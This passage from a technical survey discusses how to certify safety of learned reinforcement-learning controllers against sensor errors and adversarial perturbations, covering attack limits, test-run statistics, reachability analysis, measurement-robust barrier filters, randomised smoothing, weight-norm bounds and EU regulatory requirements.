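Xu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Without the constraint on worst-case cost, the cost under the correlated attack rose to between 5 and 28. When they removed the two reward constraints instead, the cost stayed below 3 in every task, but the reward under attack fell by 8 to 29 percent. The safety therefore comes from the estimate of worst-case cost, which doesn't depend on the errors being correlated.

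### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

Some loss is unavoidable when the same reading can come from two true states that need different actions. A car that acts only on its current speedometer reading and must never speed needs a margin for error, so it drives more slowly than it needs to whenever the reading is right. If the readings still identify the true state, as they may in the Atari games of Li and colleagues, robustness need not reduce the reward. In linear control, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss, so some is unavoidable there too.

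If a trained policy stays within the safety limit under the worst errors, then staying safe under those errors requires giving up no more reward than that policy does. In Car-Run, adversarial training gave up 10 percent of the reward, while the car trained with the successful KL penalty gave up less than 2 percent and stayed within the limit under the same attacks. Most of the 10 percent loss was therefore avoidable, unless the attacks missed readings that would have made the car with the KL penalty unsafe. The adversarially trained car was also safer than the task required, since its safety cost under attack was almost zero and the limit was 5.

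In Car-Circle, changing the training method recovered part of the lost reward. When Liu and colleagues trained FOCOPS on the maximum-reward attack, it earned 306 with correct readings, and its cost under attack was below 2. The PPO-Lagrangian version earned 275 at a similar cost. The undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy earned 447, so the unavoidable loss of reward is at most about 32 percent, not 39, again assuming that the attacks found the worst readings.

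A fair comparison measures the reward lost to robustness from the best nominal policy that any method has found. FOCOPS became robust without losing any reward relative to its own baseline, but that baseline, 304 without adversarial training, was a third below what PPO-Lagrangian had achieved. A method that starts far from the nominal optimum can appear to gain robustness without losing reward because it has already given up the reward that robustness might require.

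In Drone-Circle, the policy trained on the maximum-cost attack earned a reward of 310 with correct readings and 394 under that attack, and its cost stayed below 1 in both cases. So the drone could safely fly a more rewarding route, but it did so only when its readings were wrong. Training on a mixture of runs with correct readings and runs under attack might recover some of that reward, because the policy would also be trained under the conditions it is meant for.

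A designer could also repeat the training at smaller and smaller perturbation radii. If the best action changes gradually with the state, the unavoidable loss should shrink towards zero with the radius. Any loss that remains at a radius of, say, 0.001 would then come mainly from the training method. Where the best action changes abruptly, as it does in front of the barrier, some of the loss could be unavoidable even at that radius.

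## What it takes to certify a learned controller

A certificate has to cover every allowed error, including those that no test or attack has produced. Let Δ(ε) be the most that reading errors of size up to ε can add to a policy's cost return. The policy is robustly safe at that radius exactly when

$$V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)+\Delta(\varepsilon)\le\kappa.$$

Δ(ε) is never negative, because the readings may be correct. So if a policy's nominal cost return equals κ, as it must for the optimal policy of a tempting task (Lemma 2), an engineer can certify the policy only if no error of size ε raises its cost. The car on rails that picks its speed at random meets this condition because it ignores its sensors, but few policies that use their readings to steer or brake will meet it.

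The designer therefore has to create the slack before certification starts. If a policy fails the check, the designer can train another one with a lower cost limit or a margin in its speed, or install better sensors to reduce ε. Checking the same policy again may produce a tighter proof, but it doesn't lower the policy's cost.

A proof usually gives only an upper bound on Δ(ε), and the slack has to be at least as large as that bound. In the earlier example with a limit of 5, each unit of slack lowers the reward return by 4 from its maximum of 76. Suppose errors add at most 1 unit of cost, but the best available proof only bounds the increase at 3. A robustly safe policy could then earn 72, while one that the designer can certify earns at most 64, so two thirds of the lost reward is due to the loose proof.

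When Liu and colleagues attacked Car-Run policies, the attacks added far more cost than the policies' slack allowed, so no proof, however tight, could certify those policies at a radius of 0.05.

### What clean test runs can show

If a policy violates its safety rule in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5.8 percent, the chance of 50 clean runs is still 5 percent. Fifty clean runs therefore rule out only violation rates above 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

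| Clean runs in a row | Highest violation rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot stayed on its track in all five tests with random errors, but those tests alone can't rule out that it would leave the track in 45 percent of such runs.

Showing that a controller meets a limit on expected cost can take more clean runs than showing that its probability of violation is below 5 percent, because a rare violation can incur a large cost. In Car-Run, a car can incur 2 units of cost at every step, which adds up to about 253 units over a run after discounting. If 5.8 percent of runs had violations, the expected cost could be almost 15. The designer needs 151 clean runs to show that the expected cost is below 5.

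If the policy's runs do incur some cost, the number of tests depends on the slack. For a mixture of a policy that always costs 1 and one that always costs 11, about 57 runs are typically enough to show at 95 percent confidence that the average cost is below 5 if the true average is 4. If the true average is 4.9, it takes about 6,400 runs. If it is exactly 5, no number of runs is enough, because the true average isn't below the limit. So a policy without slack is hard to certify statistically even if its sensors are perfect.

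These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. In Drone-Run, each of Liu and colleagues' five undefended policies completed its 50 runs without measurable cost, yet the attacks pushed their average cost far over the limit. Another thousand clean runs would have lowered the upper bound on the violation rate under correct readings, but would not have tested how the policies respond to wrong ones.

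### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

The cost under an attack is only a lower bound on the worst case, because another way of falsifying the readings may do more damage. An attack can therefore show that a policy is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

Remark 1 of Liu and colleagues, which guarantees that a policy safe under the maximum-cost attack is safe under every allowed error, closes this gap only if the attack finds the true maximum. In practice, they look for a reading that solves a simpler problem at each step:

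$$\max_{\tilde s\,:\,\|\tilde s-s\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here s is the true state, s̃ is the false reading, and Q_c is the expected cost return after action a in state s. The attack searches for the false reading that leads the policy to the action with the highest Q_c.

The search uses gradient ascent and may stop at a local maximum. The learned estimate of Q_c also assumes correct readings from the next step on, so it underestimates the harm from errors that do damage only in combination. Nudging a car 5 centimetres towards the line is harmless if the next reading is right, but twenty such nudges in a row can push it across. Finally, the engineer has to estimate the cost under attack from a limited number of runs.

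One of Liu and colleagues' own results shows how misleading a failed attack can be. They trained Drone-Run policies on random errors and then tested them with several attacks. The average cost was only 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack, but it was 33 under the maximum-reward attack. It was 31 under a cruder attack that acts only in states where the estimated future cost is high and picks the reading that changes the action most. An engineer who applied Remark 1 to the maximum-cost result would therefore have certified an unsafe drone.

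Trying every sensor reading isn't practical. With ten inputs and ten possible values for each, there are ten billion readings to check in every state. Proof methods avoid this by bounding the effect of all allowed readings at once.

| Method | What the engineer must know | What it proves | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Dynamics, network weights, error bounds | A hard limit on the state for a fixed number of steps | Optimisation before use |
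| Barrier function with an error allowance | Dynamics and an error bound for each reading | A hard limit on the state, as long as the filter finds an allowed command | A small optimisation at every step |
| Randomised smoothing | A bound on the total error in a run | A bound on expected reward, with the same formula for cost | Many test runs |
| Sensitivity bound | Network weights and the largest reward per step | A bound on the reward lost to errors | Norms of the weight matrices |

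### Following every possible trajectory

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, such as all positions within 10 centimetres of mid-lane, computes where the system could be one step later, and repeats the calculation from the resulting set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no run from the starting set can enter it.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems controlled by a neural network. It assumes known linear dynamics, with an extension to polynomial ones. Sensor errors and outside disturbances may take any value within known bounds at each step. The sensor bounds serve as ε, so a successful proof establishes robust safety with a hard rule instead of the expected-cost limit.

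The exact sets are too hard to compute, so Everett and colleagues compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. They bound each neuron's response between two straight lines over the range of inputs it could receive. Combining these lines through the network gives an upper and a lower bound on the command, each a linear function of the reading. They insert these bounds into the dynamics and solve a linear program to find the furthest the state can go in each direction. For box-shaped sets, a direct formula replaces the linear program and is more than ten times faster.

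The analysis is much more accurate when it keeps each command tied to the reading that produced it. A car on the left of its lane steers right, and a car on the right steers left. A simpler analysis finds the extreme commands over the whole set and assumes each can occur at any position, so it includes a car on the left that steers further left. The errors from these impossible combinations build up at every step.

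The table compares methods on a system that has a position and a velocity and is controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons each. The excess area is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme commands from every state | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Linear bounds | 0.017 | 1,590 |
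| Linear bounds, starting set split into 16 parts | 0.26 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming | 43 | 207 |
| Semidefinite programming, starting set split | 670 | 12 |

Everett and colleagues report bounds 5 times tighter than those of the previous best method, computed 150 times faster. In that comparison, only their method splits the starting set. When both methods split it, the older one gives bounds almost three times tighter but is about 2,500 times slower.

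Even an excess area of 34 means the computed box is about six times as long in each direction as the region the system was seen to reach. The controller must stay far enough from the unsafe region that this larger box misses it too. A car that drives within a few percent of the speed limit may be safe under every allowed error and still fail this check.

On a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the method covered sensor errors of up to 0.001 and disturbances of up to 0.005. It bounded 12 time steps in 0.11 seconds. For a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables, it took about 25 seconds. These times are short, but the bounds loosen with every step, and one run of Car-Run has 200 steps. Everett and colleagues leave uncertainty in the dynamics themselves to future work, and note that cameras and lidar will require realistic measurement models.

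A hard rule is stricter than the cost limit in a CMDP, but the same reachable sets can also bound the cost. If they touch the unsafe region at no more than five steps, and each of those steps adds at most 1 to the cost, the total cost of any run is at most 5. The policy must be deterministic or have bounded randomness. A Gaussian policy like those of Liu and colleagues can in principle produce any action, so an engineer would have to verify and deploy its average action instead.

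*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) starts from a target set, such as an obstacle, and finds the states from which the network would drive the system into it. It certifies a simplified ground robot in a collision-avoidance task where the forward method fails. The barrier example suggests why the forward method fails. If some cars pass on the left and others on the right, a single box around all of them also contains the barrier, although no car hits it.

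Everett and colleagues also have a backward method, which finds states that are certain to reach the target but may miss others that do. This is enough to show that a car will reach its parking space, but to show that it will avoid an obstacle, the analysis must include every state from which the car could hit it. The method also assumes perfect sensor readings, so it would have to be extended before it could certify robustness to sensor error.

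### How large a controller the tools can handle

ARCH-COMP, an annual event for verification tools, includes a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools were run on 12 benchmark problems.

The networks are small. In the adaptive cruise control problem, the controller has five layers of 20 neurons and receives five numbers, such as its own speed and the distance to the car ahead. The tools have to show that the gap stays large enough for 5 seconds after the car ahead suddenly brakes. A controller for a simple vehicle has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the vehicle's starting position may vary by only 5 centimetres in each direction. An aircraft collision-avoidance system uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues write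 that methods of this kind still can't handle the very large networks used in many practical applications.

Tracking the physical system through time is an obstacle to certification, as is the number of neurons in the controller. The network analysis in one tool, CROWN-Reach, can reportedly scale to very large networks on graphics processors, but the tool must still track the system on ordinary processors. It also splits the set of starting states to keep the bounds tight.

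Recent progress has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports speed-ups of up to ten times over the year before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) found comparable results on the same 12 problems, with slightly shorter computing times for two tools. The 2026 round also used these problems.

Even a complete set of proofs on these benchmarks would leave sensor errors largely untested, because the network generally receives the true state at regular intervals and the uncertainty is mainly in where a run starts. What a proof covers also depends on how the model handles timing, so a proof for continuous feedback doesn't automatically apply to a controller that reads its sensors ten times a second. One tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, while the others hold each command until the next reading. Manzanas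 Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two problems to this difference.

### Safety filters that read the same sensors

A designer can also leave the learned policy unverified and put a filter between it and the motors. The filter lets safe commands through and changes the others as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At every moment, the command has to satisfy

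$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary itself it may not move outwards. If the condition always holds, the system never leaves the safe set. The guarantee is a hard state constraint with no fixed time limit, and it applies whatever the policy does.

If the filter directly controls a car's sideways speed, h can be the car's distance to the boundary line. With α equal to 1 per second, the car may approach the line at up to 50 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away.

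Now suppose the position sensor overstates the car's distance from the line by 20 centimetres. When the car reaches the line, the filter calculates a distance of 20 centimetres and still allows the car to move outwards at 20 centimetres per second. The car can end up 20 centimetres over the line while the filter's condition holds throughout. If the policy uses the same sensor, its steering is wrong in the same direction.

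As in the speedometer example, optimisation makes errors in the filter's reading more likely to matter. If driving closer to the line brings more reward, a policy trained with the filter in place drives as close as the filter allows, so any error in the reading directly changes the car's distance from the line.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add an allowance for measurement error. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε the largest possible error in it. The filter now requires

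$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\varepsilon\,\big(\ell_1+\ell_2\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(\hat x).$$

The constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ bound how quickly the terms of the original condition change with the state, so the subtracted term covers the worst state consistent with the reading. This term grows with the command u when the effect of a command depends on the state, because a strong command then does more harm if the filter's estimate of the state is wrong.

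For the car, the condition simplifies to treating the line as 20 centimetres closer than the reading. The car then stops at the line if the sensor is faulty and 20 centimetres short of it if the sensor is correct. Giving up that distance is what allows the controller to be certified.

The filter can work only if some command satisfies the condition, and there may be no such command when the measurement error is too large. Designers often allow a small, heavily penalised violation of the condition so that the calculation always returns an answer. Dean and colleagues note that the filter may then fail to enforce the safety constraint.

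In the first test of the method, a simulated Segway had to keep its tilt within bounds while its tilt reading was off by a constant 0.2. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside from the same starting point. In a second test, a learned model estimated the position and tilt from camera images, and again only the robust filter kept the Segway safe.

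These runs fall short of a strict proof in two respects. Dean and colleagues estimated the constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ from the slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, so the true values would be higher if there were a steeper stretch between those points. In the camera test, the largest estimation error on the robust filter's run was 0.201, above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe.

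The theorem also requires known dynamics and measurements that uniquely determine the state. For a learned sensor, a reliable error bound ε is even harder to obtain. A low average error isn't enough because the bound has to hold at every state the system visits, as in Li and colleagues' argument about narrow spikes.

Dean and colleagues show how much data this requires. For a certain class of models, the error at a state is at most a fixed term plus a noise term divided by the square root of the number of training images from nearby states. Suppose the fixed term is 0.05 and the noise term is 0.5. The designer then needs 100 nearby images where the filter can tolerate an error of 0.1, and 2,500 where it can tolerate only 0.06. The designer should therefore collect the most images where the safety condition leaves the least room for error.

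A robust filter must solve a small convex optimisation problem, a second-order cone program, at every control step. The computation this requires does not depend on the size of the policy network, which is an advantage over reachability analysis.

### Certifying a policy by adding noise

Randomised smoothing also works for a network of any size. The controller adds random noise to each sensor reading before passing it to the policy. A sensor error then only shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy readings. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the distributions with and without the error overlap almost completely, so the policy behaves in nearly the same way on average.

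Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a run contains a violation with probability p when the sensors are correct. With sensor errors, the probability is at most

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad \delta=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|_2^2}.$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and δ is the total size of the errors in a run. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that such bounds hold even if an attacker chooses each error after seeing the run so far. Wu, Li and colleagues use smoothing in *CROP* (2022) to certify individual actions as well as the reward of a run.

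Both works certify reward, but the same mathematics applies to any bounded quantity, including cost. The table gives the bound on the violation probability for a 200-step run when σ = 0.2 and p = 0.1 percent. The error is the same size in every reading of every sensor.

| Error in each reading | One sensor | Ten sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 4.7% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 67% | almost 100% |

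The guarantee weakens quickly because δ adds up over the steps and the sensors. It is more useful for short runs, or for an attacker who can falsify only a few readings, than for a miscalibrated sensor that is always wrong.

For a limit on expected cost, the engineer divides the cost by its largest possible value and uses the result as p. In Car-Run, a run can cost up to 253 units. With one sensor and an error of 0.01, the policy needs a cost return of at most about 0.7 without errors to guarantee a cost return of at most 5 with them. The certificate therefore reserves more than four fifths of the allowed cost for even this small error.

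The added noise also makes driving harder. In the example, the noise is 20 times as large as the error it protects against. Random errors of up to 0.05 already pushed the undefended Car-Run policies over their limit, so the designer would have to train the policy with the noise added. More noise gives a stronger certificate for a given p, but it usually raises p as well.

The test runs that establish p take the most computing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 0.1 percent takes 2,995 runs without a failure. That many runs would be expensive on a road. They can be done cheaply in a simulator, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the simulator.

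### Bounds from the network's weights

The certificate that takes the least computation uses only the network's weights. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and therefore on how much a wrong reading can change the policy's actions. Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues turns such a limit into a bound on cost.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply the idea to pruning, which makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. They bound the reward that a policy can lose to errors of size ε by

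$$2R\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon.$$

R is the largest reward for a single step, and L̃ is the product of the matrix sizes. For a Gaussian policy, c gets smaller as the spread of its actions gets wider. Setting a weight to zero can't increase the size of any matrix, so it never makes the bound worse.

This theorem is about the bound, and a tighter bound doesn't mean the policy became more robust. For example, a network could have two hidden units that both copy a sensor reading. Its output is 5 times the first unit minus 5 times the second, which is always zero, so sensor errors have no effect. If pruning removes the second unit's connection to the output, the output becomes 5 times the reading. The bound L̃ falls from 10 to about 7, while the true sensitivity rises from 0 to 5. Pedley and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't establish their claim that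 pruning never makes a policy less robust.

The bound is also very loose, because it contains the same constant as Zhang and colleagues' bound. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, it is informative only if L̃ε is below about 0.01. A network with three matrices of size 5 has L̃ = 125, so the errors would have to be smaller than 0.00008. Pruning that halves L̃ would double this limit, but it would still be far below the errors in Liu and colleagues' tests.

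Pedley and colleagues derive a trade-off from the same approach. The shortfall in reward under attack, compared with any reference policy, is at most the sum of three terms: the original network's shortfall without errors, the reward that pruning might lose, and the loss that errors might cause in the pruned network. Pruning raises the second term and lowers the third, so the best amount of pruning is somewhere between none and all. Since the terms are upper bounds, the designer still has to find that amount by experiment.

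In experiments on simulated robots, moderate pruning helped. The best balance between reward with and without attacks came from removing 30 to 50 percent of the weights for a one-legged hopper and 50 to 70 percent for a running cheetah. For a two-legged walker, the reward under attack rose with pruning at first but collapsed once more than half of the weights were gone. Part of the collapse may come from a general loss of skill, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the gap between normal and attacked performance grew.

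Gains were also smaller and less consistent against an attack that lowers the policy's estimated future reward. These results are rewards under particular attacks, so they don't certify anything. The tasks also have no safety cost. An engineer who wants a cost certificate has to replace R with the largest single-step cost, and the resulting bound is just as loose.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires evidence of robustness but doesn't prescribe any of these proofs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. It doesn't set a perturbation radius or a tolerated rate of violations. Cars and aircraft fall largely under the rules of their own sectors instead.

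In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions for the learned component, verify that the trained model is stable across them, and test its robustness in adverse conditions. That edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later.

Neither document specifies how much slack a constrained controller should have. The designer has to work that out before training, from the accuracy of the sensors, the safety requirement and the looseness of the intended proof. A sensor specification that gives only an average error won't be enough for reachability analysis or a robust filter, since both need a bound on the largest error.
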